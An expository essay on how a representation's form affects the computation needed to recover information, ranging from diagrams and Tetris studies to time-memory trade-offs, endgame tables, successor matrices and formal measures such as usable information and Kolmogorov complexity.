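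The program started with 15 items. Rules standing in for what a person sees in the drawing added 78 more, including points, angles and triangles, in 41 steps. The geometry rules then finished the proof in five steps, adding 10 items. About nine-tenths of the steps therefore made explicit what a person would see by looking at the diagram.

The diagram also reduced search. Larkin and Simon estimated that finding one item in a list of 48 takes 24 checks on average, so a rule with ten conditions takes about 240 checks. In the diagram, the items that most rules need are in only one or two places, so finding them takes 24 to 48 checks.

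Larkin and Simon assumed that a viewer can read the 78 items off a diagram with essentially no computation. This assumption is plausible for anyone who can recognise a triangle, but they did not test it, and most of the diagram's advantage in this problem depends on it. In *External Cognition*, Scaife and Rogers repeat an earlier complaint that nobody has a clear idea of the cognitive processes by which pictures help people understand text, and they think the complaint applies equally to learning and problem solving with any kind of graphics.

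Diagrams can also help with subjects that are not spatial. On a graph of supply and demand, a tax on the manufacturer moves the supply line up by the amount of the tax. A reader can see that the lines now cross at a higher price, and that the price has risen by less than the tax. But the reader has to know how to use the graph. Larkin and Simon suggest that physics students who refuse to draw diagrams may lack the rules for drawing conclusions from them, which would make the diagrams of little use to them.

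### Comparing ways of using a representation

Waszek argues that Simon's account amounts to describing a representation by the operations that are fast on it. Simon also spoke of how a representation organises its data, for instance as a list in which each item leads to the next. If this means that a reader can get quickly from one item to the next, it only restates which operation is fast. If it means that the order is explicit, then by Kirsh's test the order can be accessed in constant time, which is again a claim about fast operations. If it means a particular arrangement in memory, the definition applies to only one kind of machine, but Simon intended it to cover minds and paper too.

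The model of the pulley diagram makes it quick to get from each part to the parts attached to it. A table of attachments could do the same, so for this purpose Simon's account, oddly, treats the diagram and the table as the same representation. It can also treat one drawing as two representations, depending on the reader. A trained geometer immediately sees which angles are equal where a line crosses two parallels, but a novice has to work it out, as Larkin and Simon's program did. Waszek concludes that Simon's method compares representations only together with a particular way of using them.

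In any cost-based measure, the cost therefore depends on the representation, the question and the method together. Kirsh's measure concerns the least work a reader could do, but a simulation or experiment usually measures only the work required by the method its subject used. The 138 checks are therefore an upper limit on the search needed to solve the pulley problem from the list, since a reader with a better method would need fewer. A low count shows that the information is easy for that reader to get, but a high count may only mean that the reader used a poor method.

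The same difficulty weakens Simon's plan for settling the imagery debate. Waszek points out that if theorists may assume any set of fast operations for any format, response times can't reveal which format the mind uses. Simon himself cited a model by Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter that explained the rotation results through a series of discrete steps. The timings are good evidence of how much work the task takes, but they don't show whether people do that work on an image.

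### Changing the world to save computation

Readers can change the representation they are given. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, studied how people change what they see in Tetris, a video game in which shapes made of four squares fall one at a time. Each key press turns a shape 90 degrees or moves it sideways, and players try to fill complete rows. Kirsh and Maglio recorded the timing of every key press, tested players on mental rotation, and built a program that computes where a shape should go before moving it.

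If people played like the program, they would make only the turns they needed, an average of 1.5 for a shape with four different orientations. Players made more than this, and even experts regularly made extra turns. Some turns came within 100 milliseconds of a shape's appearance, before it was fully visible. Kirsh and Maglio call a move *pragmatic* if its main purpose is to bring the player physically closer to the goal, and *epistemic* if its main purpose is to make the player's own thinking faster, easier or more reliable.

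One reason to turn a shape on the screen is that turning it mentally may take longer. Players could physically turn a shape in as little as 100 milliseconds, while Kirsh and Maglio estimated that a mental turn takes 800 to 1,200. Their estimate comes from a pilot study in which three players judged whether pairs of shapes were identical or mirror images, and it appears to include the time needed to recognise the shapes and press a button. On their graph, response times rise roughly in a straight line between 0 and 180 degrees and stay within a scale of 0.6 to 1.3 seconds, so a 90-degree turn can have added at most about 350 milliseconds. A physical turn takes 300 milliseconds if it includes the 200 that Kirsh and Maglio allow for choosing the key. The time saved may therefore be small, though a physical turn also spares the player from holding an image in mind.

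The evidence is stronger for early turns that reveal a shape. At medium speed, a shape enters the screen at one square every 150 milliseconds, so players see only part of it at first. Turning it shows the rest 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Players did this more often when the visible part and its column together still fit several shapes. When the column was enough to identify the shape, they turned it no more often than one they could identify from the visible part alone. None of them reported noticing that different shapes start in different columns. This pattern is hard to explain if players were only trying to get the shape into its final position.

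In about 1% of drops, players first moved the shape to the nearest wall and back, apparently to count the columns. This takes the shape away from its target, so it can't be a direct step towards the goal. The average drop height at the three skill levels was normally 13 to 16 squares, but it was 19 to 20 after this check. Judging the right column is harder from higher up, so the check is most useful there.

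Kirsh and Maglio found that they couldn't estimate the value of such moves without knowing how the player thinks. The value of turning a Tetris shape half a second after it appears, for example, depends on what the player is trying to work out at that moment. An economist, by contrast, can estimate how much a shopper might save by visiting one more camera shop without knowing how the shopper reasons.

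Kirsh argued in 2010 that people make drawings and notes not only to save effort. A drawing also makes a general claim concrete. Someone sketching a right triangle has to choose the lengths of its sides, which a sentence about its median leaves open. The sketch is easier to think about, but it shows only one triangle, while the sentence covers all right triangles. The two are therefore not informationally equivalent, and the person still has to judge whether the result depends on the lengths they chose.

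A drawing also stays in place while a mental picture fades, so people can measure and discuss it. The choreographer Bill Forsythe explained how a body twists by adding the outline of a solid shape to a video of himself moving. Viewers could then ask which movements keep the top of the shape parallel to its base. Some dancers can imagine such a shape without the outline, but Kirsh thinks that problems eventually become too complex for anyone to solve in their head, and that drawing then lets people find answers they couldn't find otherwise.

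## Storing an answer or computing it when needed

A reader who needs the same information many times can compute it once and store the result. This makes the information explicit, but someone has to compute it in advance, and the stored result takes up space and may go out of date.

Suppose a program has to find one name in a list of 1,000,000. If the names are in no particular order, the program must check them one by one. This takes 1,000,000 checks if the name is last or missing, and about 500,000 on average if the name is in the list. If the names are in alphabetical order, the program can compare the name with the middle entry, discard the half that can't contain it, and repeat. Twenty comparisons are enough, because halving 1,000,000 twenty times gives a number less than one.

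A *hash table* is usually faster still. The program does a fixed calculation on the letters of each name to get a slot number, and stores the name in that slot. To find the name later, it repeats the calculation and goes straight to the slot. Two names sometimes get the same slot, so the program may have to check more than one name. With enough spare slots, the average number of checks stays about the same however long the list is. For example, a table with 2,000,000 slots for 1,000,000 names has at least half its slots empty.

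Sorting the list takes about 20 million comparisons. Each later search saves about 500,000 checks, so about forty searches make up for the work of sorting. A program that needs only one name should search the unsorted list.

The best arrangement also depends on what the program needs to do. In a sorted list, the next name in alphabetical order is the next entry, but a hash table scatters neighbouring names, so finding the next one means going through the whole table. Adding a name to an unsorted list takes one step, but adding one to a sorted list of a million names without gaps means moving 500,000 names on average.

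### Storing some of the answers

A program can also store a fraction of the answers and compute the rest from them. Suppose f(x) is easy to compute from x, but there is no known shortcut for finding x from f(x). With N possible inputs, a program without a table may have to try all N. A program with a full table needs N entries but only one lookup. *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* (Hellman, 1980) describes a method that uses a smaller table than the second program and takes fewer steps to find x than the first.

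The program first picks m inputs at random. Starting from each one, it applies f repeatedly for t steps to form a chain, and stores only the chain's first and last values in a table. Later, to find the input that produced a given output y, the program applies f to y repeatedly until it reaches a stored last value. It then recomputes that chain from the start until it reaches y. The value just before y is the answer. Most of the answers are therefore implicit in the table, and recovering one takes about t steps.

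Two chains that reach the same value are identical from then on, so a very large table would mostly repeat itself. Hellman showed that there is little to gain from making a table larger than mt² = N. A table of that size covers at most mt inputs, or one in every t. The program therefore needs about t tables, each built with a slightly different version of f. The total memory M is mt entries, and searching every table takes T = t² steps. This gives

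T·M² = t² · m²t² = (mt²)² = N²

For N = 10¹², the program could use 10⁴ tables with 10⁴ chains each. It would store 10⁸ entries and need about 10⁸ steps to find an input. Searching without a table would take 10¹² steps, and a full table would need 10¹² entries. Doubling the memory would cut the time to a quarter.

Building the tables takes about N steps, as many as one complete search, so the method is only worthwhile if the tables are used repeatedly. It can also fail because the tables don't cover every input. In a small trial with 1,024 inputs, Hellman's twenty tables covered 81.3% of them.

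The formula also assumes that f behaves like a random function. *The Function-Inversion Problem* describes Hellman's trade-off as the best known, and reports that Amos Fiat and Moni Naor extended the method to every function, though the extended method is less efficient. Their version gives T·M³ = N³, ignoring smaller factors. For N = 10¹² and M = 10⁹, Hellman's formula gives 10⁶ steps and theirs gives 10⁹.

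### Storing every answer in a chess endgame

Chess endgame tables give the result of every position with only a few pieces left, assuming perfect play. Programs build them backwards, first finding the positions in which a player is checkmated, then those in which the opponent can checkmate on the next move, and so on.

Complete chess endgame tables now exist for up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues report in *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data* that these take up 17 TiB (a TiB is about 1.1 trillion bytes) in Syzygy, the most widely used format. The free chess site Lichess, in its announcement *Op1*, puts the number of legal positions at about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ with seven pieces and 3.8 × 10¹⁶ with eight, roughly 90 times as many. The site now offers tables for 1.3% of the eight-piece positions, and these alone take up 63 TiB. They cover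 positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn block each other's path, which account for about half of the eight-piece endings in real games. Lichess says that full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon".

Most chess programs that use endgame tables still do some computation to recover an answer. The Syzygy tables use less than half a bit per seven-piece position, although distinguishing a win, a draw and a loss would take more than one bit without compression. The tables are this small partly because they leave some answers out. Where a player can capture a piece, Syzygy often stores a value that compresses well instead of the true result, and the program works out the result by checking the positions after each capture.

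Gomboc and colleagues stored the same results for chess endgames with three to five pieces in several formats, then compared their size and lookup time. An uncompressed file took up 113,121 MiB (a MiB is about a million bytes). The Syzygy format took up 378 MiB, but looking up a position took about 13 times as long. A decision diagram took up 786 MiB on disk and 1,771 MiB in memory, and lookups took only about 23% longer than with the uncompressed file.

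A decision diagram is a network of yes-or-no questions about the position, in which identical parts appear only once. It saves so much space while adding so little time partly because more than 90% of the inputs covered by the uncompressed file are either impossible, such as two pieces on one square, or duplicates of another position by symmetry. Saving space has to take more time only after this kind of waste is removed.

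### Translating a formula once

Programs also use decision diagrams to store logical formulas. *The Language of Search* (2011) describes *knowledge compilation* as converting knowledge from one formal language into another that makes certain reasoning tasks tractable. The conversion may be slow, but a program does it only once and can then answer many questions quickly.

Suppose a machine has 20 places for parts, and each place needs part A, part B or both. The manufacturer can write this as 20 short rules. A program could instead list every permitted machine. Each place has three options, so the list has 3²⁰ entries, or about 3.5 billion. A shorter list could specify one required part for each place, A or B, and leave the other optional, but it would still have 2²⁰ entries, just over a million.

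For this problem, it is better to keep the rules nested than to write out the combinations. In *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, Darwiche and Marquis (2011) call a formula *decomposable* if the parts it joins with "and" share no variables. The 20 rules are about different places, so they meet this condition. A program can therefore check whether a permitted machine exists by checking each rule separately.

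To count the permitted machines, the program also needs the alternatives within each rule to exclude one another. It can rewrite "A or B" as "A, or B without A". The first alternative allows two options, since B may be present or absent, and the second allows one. That makes three options for each of the 20 places, so the program can calculate the total of 3²⁰ machines without listing them.

The difficulty comes when rules share variables. A compiler can make two such rules decomposable by splitting them into cases, one for each combination of values of the shared variables. Ten shared variables can produce 1,024 cases, and further splits can multiply that number. The compiler can sometimes merge many of these cases.

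There is probably no form that avoids the problem altogether. Darwiche and Marquis cite a classical result about questions of the type "does it follow that at least one of these statements is true?" If some form stayed reasonably small for every formula and always allowed quick answers to these questions, a hierarchy of problem classes that computer scientists believe to be distinct would collapse. "Reasonably small" means that the form's size grows no faster than a fixed power of the original formula's size. "Quick" means that the time to answer grows no faster than a fixed power of the compiled form's size, so a quick answer from an exponentially large form can still take exponentially long relative to the original formula.

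Darwiche and Marquis compared more than a dozen forms by their size and by which operations are quick on them. Stricter conditions generally make more questions quick to answer but the formula larger. One exception is DNF, the form used for the list of alternatives in the machine example. It can be much larger than a nested decomposable formula, yet it doesn't make any more of their questions quick to answer. They therefore recommend working out which operations an application needs, then choosing the most compact form that supports them.

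Those operations include changes to the knowledge itself. In every form that Darwiche and Marquis studied, a program can quickly fix the value of a variable, for instance after learning that a part is out of stock. Adding rules is harder, because none of the compiled forms lets a program quickly combine an unlimited number of formulas with "and". Some let it quickly combine two, but the result can be larger than either, so repeated additions can still make the formula unmanageably large. The manufacturer can therefore respond to a shortage immediately, but may have to compile everything again to add a set of new safety rules.

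In Simon's terms, all these forms are informationally equivalent but not computationally equivalent. They also differ in how much work they take to keep up to date.

### What goes out of date

The amount of computation needed to recover an answer depends on what the system stores. Suppose a robot moves among 1,000 states, such as rooms, some of which contain rewards. It follows a fixed policy, or rule for choosing its next move. It has to work out the *value* of each state, which is the total reward it can expect from there on. Each extra step before a reward multiplies that reward by a discount γ, here 0.9, so later rewards count for less.

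Let R be the list of rewards in the 1,000 states, and let T be a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in one step. *Reward Bases* derives the values V by adding up the rewards after zero steps, one step, two steps and so on:

V = R + γTR + γ²T²R + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)R = MR

Here I is the identity matrix, which represents staying in the same state. M is the *successor matrix*, and the sum in brackets equals (I − γT)⁻¹. Peter Dayan introduced this way of splitting up the calculation. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains that each entry in M is the expected number of future visits to one state when starting from another, with later visits discounted.

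The robot could store only the values, or M and the rewards. It could also store just T and the rewards, and calculate a value whenever it needs one. One way is to start with every value at zero and repeatedly replace V with R + γTV. Each round reduces the maximum error by 10%, so 44 rounds bring it to about 1% of its starting size. If every state can lead to every other, each round takes a million multiplications by the entries in T.

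| What the robot stores | Numbers stored | Work to value one state | If rewards change | If transitions change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 1,000 | One lookup | Values go out of date | Values go out of date |
| Successor matrix and rewards | 1,001,000 | 1,000 multiplications | Correct once the robot learns the new rewards | Matrix goes out of date |
| Transitions and rewards | Up to 1,001,000 | About 44 million multiplications | Correct once the robot learns the new rewards | Correct once the robot learns the new transitions |

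Planning takes much less computation if each state leads to only a few others. With at most four possible next states per state, T needs only 4,000 probabilities, and 44 rounds take about 176,000 multiplications by those probabilities. M may still need a million entries, 250 times as many as T, because the robot can eventually reach distant states.

Suppose room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, while room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6. Room 5 contains 10 coins and room 6 contains one. Ignoring the discount, room 1 is worth 10 and room 2 is worth 1. Now someone swaps the coins, and the robot learns this by starting from rooms 3 and 4. If it stored only values, its value for room 1 is still 10, because it hasn't been back there. If it stored M, the row for room 1 still correctly predicts a visit to room 5, and multiplying that row by the new rewards gives 1.

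If someone instead swaps the doors, so that room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5, M gives the wrong answer because its row for room 1 still predicts a visit to room 5 and its 10 coins. A robot that stored single transitions gets the right value by combining the old step from room 1 to room 3 with the new step from room 3 to room 6.

The robot could correct M without revisiting every room. When the transitions from one state change, a standard formula for updating an inverse corrects the whole matrix in about two million multiplications, compared with about a billion for inverting it from scratch. But a robot that learns M from experience, as in *Reward Bases*, updates only the row for the state it has just left, so the rows for earlier states stay out of date until it passes through them again.

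A change in rewards can also make M out of date indirectly, because M predicts where the robot will go under its current policy. If 100 coins appear in a room the robot used to avoid, the best policy changes, but M still predicts the old route.

### How people respond to changes

Psychologists have used the same kinds of change to find out what people store. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers traditionally took success after either change as evidence of planning from a model. A successor matrix would also let people succeed when the rewards change, so researchers can detect it only by comparing how people perform after each kind of change.

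Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, made this comparison in 58 people. Participants watched two sequences of three pictures, each leading to a different reward, and said which starting picture they preferred. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the final transitions swapped. Finally, they rated the starting pictures again, without having seen them since the change.

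People revised their preferences when either the rewards or the transitions changed, but they revised them more when the rewards changed. They also took longer to respond after a change in transitions. Stored values alone can't explain this, since they would have left preferences unchanged either way. Full planning predicts equal success after both changes, and a successor matrix alone predicts no adjustment to new transitions. Momennejad and colleagues got a good fit by combining planning with a successor matrix.

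Another explanation is that people plan but find new transitions harder to learn than new rewards. The researchers tested this in a second experiment, in which people chose routes through the rooms of a castle. In one condition only the rewards changed, but this changed the best choice in a middle room. If new transitions were just harder to learn, people should have done as well here as with any other change in rewards. They did worse, about as badly as when the available routes changed. This is what we would expect if people use a successor matrix, because the matrix still reflects the old choice in the middle room.

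The experiments are good evidence that people store some multi-step predictions, but weaker evidence about how people correct those predictions. The fitted model simply takes a weighted average of the two methods. People could also update their predictions between tasks by replaying remembered events, which would produce partial success too. The slower responses suggest extra computation but don't show what is being computed.

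### Practice and recall

Practice can also replace a calculation with a stored answer. In *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (1988), the psychologist Gordon Logan asked people to judge whether equations such as A + 2 = C were correct. This one is, because C comes two letters after A. Beginners counted through the alphabet, so they took longer to add 5 than to add 2. After many sessions with the same equations, the size of the number had much less effect on how long they took.

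Logan explained this as a race between counting and recall. Each time someone solves a problem, they store a memory of it. When the problem comes up again, they start counting while their memory searches for the answer, and they give whichever answer comes first. As memories accumulate, recall comes first more often. The theory implies that practice should help mostly with the practised equations, because remembering the answer to A + 2 doesn't help with K + 2. Logan and Stuart Klapp reported in 1991 that people could get much the same benefit from memorising the answers by rote.

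However, people who respond faster after practice may still be computing the answer. In 2020, Catherine Thevenot and colleagues argued that the detailed pattern of response times in alphabet arithmetic fits counting better than recall, so people may just learn to count very quickly. If so, practice should also help them with equations they haven't practised, which it should not do if they are recalling stored answers.

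Ishita Dasgupta and Samuel Gershman argue in *Memory as a Computational Resource* (2021) that people use memory to avoid repeating computations, much as a program keeps earlier results for reuse. They apply the idea to mental arithmetic, mental imagery, planning and reasoning about probabilities. On this view, remembering an answer is useful even when a person could work it out again from what they already know.

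Reusing earlier work can also introduce errors. In experiments that Dasgupta, Gershman and others published in 2018, answering one question about probabilities influenced people's answers to a later, related question. This is consistent with people reusing part of an earlier calculation instead of starting again, even though that part may not suit the new question.

People may rely on memory even when the correct answer is close at hand. In *Soft constraints in interactive behavior*, Gray and Fu (2004) had participants program a simulated video recorder using details of television shows, such as the start time. One group could see the details throughout. A second group saw grey boxes over the details and had to move the mouse and click to uncover each one, which Gray and Fu estimated took about 1.3 seconds. A third group also had to click, but had memorised the details beforehand.

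Gray and Fu found that people using a video recorder relied on memory even when it saved them very little effort and led to more mistakes. They propose that people unconsciously choose whichever method takes less time, and count a millisecond of remembering the same as a millisecond of looking or moving the mouse. Getting the information from the screen was sometimes slower, and a delay of about a second could be enough to make people use a less reliable copy in memory. Kirsh and Maglio's Tetris players, by contrast, turned shapes on the screen when that could save them mental work.

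## Formal measures of how recoverable information is

To count the steps needed to recover information, as with the sixteen multiplications for a fifth root, a researcher must know the reader's method. Researchers rarely know the best method for telling from a neural network's activations whether a word is a noun. It is easier to choose a set of methods in advance and measure how well the best of them predicts the answer.

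Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a general measure in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their reader assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the true one. The loss is one bit if that probability was 50%, two bits if it was 25%, and zero if it was 100%.

The *predictive family* V is the set of methods the reader may use. Each method f takes an input x, or no input (written ∅), and returns a probability f[x](y) for every possible answer y. The *V-entropy* is the lowest average loss that any method in V can reach or approach:

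H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y), over all f in V

H_V(Y | ∅) = lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](y), over all f in V

*Usable information*, or V-information, is the amount by which the input lowers this loss:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Xu and colleagues put one condition on V. If some method in V can return a given prediction, V must also contain a method that returns it for every input. The reader can then always ignore the input, so usable information is never negative.

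If V contains every possible method, the best one gives the true probabilities, and usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only the methods that predict a number with a bell curve of fixed width, centred on a weighted sum of the inputs, usable information is the variance in Y that a linear regression explains, up to a choice of units.

### The exclusive-or of two coins

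Let a and b be two fair coin flips, written as 0 or 1. Their exclusive-or, Y, is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match.

| a | b | ab | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Without seeing the coins, the best prediction gives each answer a probability of 50%, for a log loss of one bit. The coins determine Y completely, so their mutual information with Y is one bit.

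A linear reader computes a score w₁a + w₂b + c and converts it into a probability that Y is 1, using the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises with the score. To predict Y correctly, the scores must be low in the first and last rows and high in the middle two. But the first and last scores add up to 2c + w₁ + w₂, and so do the middle two, so the average score is the same for both answers whatever the weights. Making the two scores within a pair unequal only adds to the average loss, so the best choice is a score of zero in every row, which gives a probability of 50% each time. The loss is still one bit, and the usable information is zero.

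If the reader also receives the product ab as a third input, Y is a weighted sum of the inputs, a + b − 2ab. With the score 10(a + b − 2ab) − 5, the reader gives the true answer a probability of 99.3% and loses about 0.01 bits. Larger weights bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information is one bit. The product alone gives 0.31 bits, and the two coins alone give none.

Anyone who has a and b can work out ab, so adding ab as a third input doesn't change the mutual information. The *data processing inequality* states the general rule that I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y) for any calculation t on X. It holds because a reader with X and unlimited computation can do the calculation too. A linear reader can't multiply a and b, so giving it ab helps. A calculation t can create usable information only if applying t and then some method in V is equivalent to a method outside V.

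### Encryption and one-way functions

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with RSA, a system in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the owner can easily decrypt it. In a toy version, the public key is the pair 33 and 3. To encrypt the number 4, the sender cubes it and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31. To decrypt it, the owner raises 31 to a secret exponent, 7, and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 4. The secret exponent comes from the prime factors of 33, which are 3 and 11. Multiplying (3 − 1) by (11 − 1) gives 20, and 7 works because 3 × 7 is one more than 20.

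Anyone who can factor 33 can find the 7. Real keys typically use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. An eavesdropper who has the public key and the encrypted message therefore has enough information to decrypt it, but not enough computing power. Let X be encrypted messages, t the decryption, V a set of methods for analysing language, and Y some label such as a message's topic. Then X and t(X) have the same mutual information with Y, but I_V(X → Y) is about zero and I_V(t(X) → Y) is not.

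Even here the result depends on V. If the message can only be "attack" or "retreat", a reader who can use the public key can encrypt both words and see which result matches the ciphertext. Practical systems add random digits to each message to prevent this.

Unlike mutual information, usable information depends on which variable is used to predict the other. For example, two large primes are easy to multiply, but their product is hard to factor. A *one-way function* is a function h that a program can compute quickly but that no fast program can reliably reverse. If V contains every fast program, I_V(X → h(X)) is far greater than I_V(h(X) → X). Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though most of modern cryptography assumes that they do.

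### Estimating usable information from examples

Researchers normally have a sample rather than the true probabilities. They can fit the best method in V to the sample twice, once with the inputs and once without, and subtract the losses. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate from N examples differs from the true value by at most

4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

Here B bounds the absolute value of the logarithm of any predicted probability, and R measures how easily methods in V can fit random noise. Both terms typically halve when the sample size quadruples. A richer family has a larger R, so it needs more examples.

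The guarantee can be loose. With B = 5, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the second term alone is about 0.39 bits. With a million examples, it falls to about 0.04 bits. Mutual information is even harder to estimate for data with many dimensions. One popular method uses batches of examples and can't return more than the logarithm of the batch size, so batches of 256 limit the estimate to 8 bits, even when the true value is higher.

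Xu and colleagues also used the measure to put video frames in order. Each video had 20 frames and showed two moving handwritten digits. In one version, the digits followed fixed rules of motion, so any frame determined any other. Every pair of frames therefore had the same mutual information, which could not be used to order them. But for a neural network that predicts images pixel by pixel, nearby frames were more informative about each other than distant ones, so an algorithm that links the most informative pairs could recover the order of frames less than nine apart.

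The choice of V matters most when someone wants to hide information. Some researchers train a network to process data about people so that a second network, the adversary, can't work out a sensitive attribute such as gender. Xu and colleagues found on three standard datasets that this worked well against the kind of adversary used in training but failed against other kinds, so low usable information for one choice of V is only weak evidence that it is low for another.

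A high score describes the best method in V, which may not be the one a system actually uses. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, a 2026 paper on causal learning, compares two systems that receive the same one bit of usable information. One applies the right rule and makes no errors, while the other gets half its answers wrong.

### Single cases and added inputs

Averages can also hide which examples are hard. *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, a 2026 paper, uses a version of the measure for single examples that Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2022. This version subtracts the loss with the input from the loss without it. Suppose a reader gives "noun" a probability of 25% before seeing a word's activations and 50% afterwards. If the word is a noun, the loss falls from two bits to one, so the value is one bit. If the probability had dropped to 12.5%, the loss would have risen to three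 bits and the value would have been minus one bit. With the best method, single examples can have negative values even though the average over all examples can't be negative.

Another extension measures how much information one input adds for a reader that already has another. In the two-coin example, if the reader already has a, then b adds one bit about Y for a reader with unlimited computation and nothing for a linear reader. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) uses this measure to compare ways of describing raters. It always gives the reader the item being rated, and measures how much each description of the rater improves the reader's prediction of the rating.

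*When Does Text Inform?* (2026) applies the same idea to forecasts that combine past measurements with written text. Its score is the share of variance that a linear regression explains using both the measurements and the text, minus the share it explains using the measurements alone. Another model first converts the text into a list of numbers, so a low score may mean either that the text is uninformative or that this model encoded it in a form a weighted sum can't use.

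### Program length and running time

All of these scores, even those for single cases, depend on methods that must do well across many cases. They can't measure how hard it is to factor one particular number, because V could include a method with the factors written into it. Kolmogorov complexity deals with this by counting the length of the program.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x, and K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y. A short program can print a million zeros, but for most strings of a million digits, no program that prints the string is much shorter than the string itself.

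Let N be the product of two primes of 1,024 bits each. A short program can find the primes by trying every divisor in turn, so K(factors | N) is small. But the search may take about 2¹⁰²⁴ divisions, a number with more than 300 digits. Much faster methods exist, but no known program for an ordinary computer is fast enough to be practical.

*Time-bounded* Kolmogorov complexity, Kᵗ(x | y), counts only programs that finish within t steps. A program can meet a strict limit by containing one of the factors and dividing N by it to get the other, but this makes the program about 1,024 bits longer. As the limit rises, shorter programs can finish in time, eventually including the simple search.

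Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, combines length and time into one number, so nobody has to choose a limit:

Kt(x | y) = smallest value of (program length in bits + log₂ of its running time)

Doubling the running time adds as much to the measure as lengthening the program by one bit. Searching 2¹⁰²⁴ divisors adds about 1,024 bits for time, and storing a factor adds about 1,024 bits for length, so the two totals are nearly equal. The same is true of any answer that a program can find only by trying every possibility. Methods faster than exhaustive search, such as the best known factoring algorithms, give a lower total than either.

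Charles Bennett's *logical depth* of a string x is the running time of the fastest program that prints x and is at most s bits longer than the shortest one, where s is a margin the user chooses. A string of a million zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is shallow too, since its shortest program more or less contains it. The seven-piece chess tables are probably deep. A short program could compute them from the rules of chess, but only with an enormous amount of computation, and a fast program would probably have to contain much of their data.

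Without a time limit, a string x contains about as much information about a string y as y does about x. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) points out that the original proof of this symmetry relies on exhaustive search, so it doesn't carry over to programs with limited time. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) credits Longpré and Mocas with showing that the symmetry fails under a time limit if one-way functions exist. Usable information is asymmetric for the same reason.

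These measures are more useful for reasoning than for measuring particular strings. No program can compute K for every string. Kᵗ is computable, but Liu and Pass (2020) prove in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that one-way functions exist if and only if every fast program fails to compute it for at least a small share of strings. The choice of programming language can also change each length by up to a fixed amount, which hardly matters for strings of millions of bits but can decide a comparison between short ones.

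### Counting the size of the decoder

Researchers who study real networks use costs they can measure. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, measure how large a decoder has to be, and call the resulting score "explicitness". They train decoders of increasing capacity on the same representation and plot the loss of each. The score is

E = 1 − A / [½ (κ_max − κ_min)(ℓ_base − ℓ_best)]

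A is the area between this curve and the lowest loss that any decoder reaches on the representation. Decoder capacity ranges from κ_min to κ_max, ℓ_base is the loss without any input, and ℓ_best is the lowest loss possible. Suppose the capacities are 0, 1 and 2, ℓ_base is 1 and ℓ_best is 0. Losses of 1, 0.5 and 0 at these capacities give an area of 1 and an E of 0, while losses of 1, 0 and 0 give an area of 0.5 and an E of 0.5. E is 1 if the smallest decoder already does as well as any other.

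A representation that contains no information also scores 1 under this formula, because no decoder improves on the smallest one. Eastwood and colleagues therefore report the lowest loss as a separate score, which they call informativeness. Kirsh's measure avoids the problem because it applies only to information a reader can eventually extract.

They tested the score on about a million photographs of a robot arm, each labelled with seven properties such as the colour of the object it held. One representation was the raw pixels. Another mixed the seven labels into weighted sums, each of which depended on all seven. With small neural networks as decoders, the mixed labels scored 1.0 and the pixels 0.82. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the mixed labels scored 0.72 and the pixels 0.80.

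The order reverses because the decoders differ in which operations they can do easily. A neural network can undo the mixing with one set of weighted sums. A decision tree compares one number at a time with a cut-off, so it needs many comparisons to approximate a weighted sum. The mixed labels are therefore more explicit than the pixels for the neural network but less explicit for the decision tree.

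The score predicted how useful a representation would be for other tasks. Across 30 representations, the correlation between the score and the performance of linear decoders on 14 further tasks was 0.96. These tasks were all simple functions of the same seven properties, so the result may not hold for very different tasks.

The user has to choose the type of decoder, how to measure its capacity, and whether to plot capacity on a linear or logarithmic scale. Changing the scale barely changed the ranking, except for raw pixels with neural networks. Larger representations also tend to look more explicit, because even a linear decoder has more weights when the representation is larger.

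### Counting bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure a decoder's complexity and its errors in the same unit, bits. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have a network's activations for a set of words, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the activations show a clear pattern, a decoder can predict most of the labels, and Alice needs few bits to correct its errors. Bob needs the decoder as well, so the bits needed to convey it also count toward the total.

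One way to communicate the decoder is to send its weights, with less precision for those that matter less. Another is the *online code*, which sends no weights. Alice sends a small first batch of labels without compression. She and Bob each train the same decoder on that batch, and she uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on all the labels sent so far before each new batch. If the decoder learns the pattern from few examples, the later batches take few bits. For the exclusive-or of two coins, a linear decoder learns nothing from a and b, so a thousand labels still take about a thousand bits. If the activations include ab, the number of bits per label soon falls towards zero.

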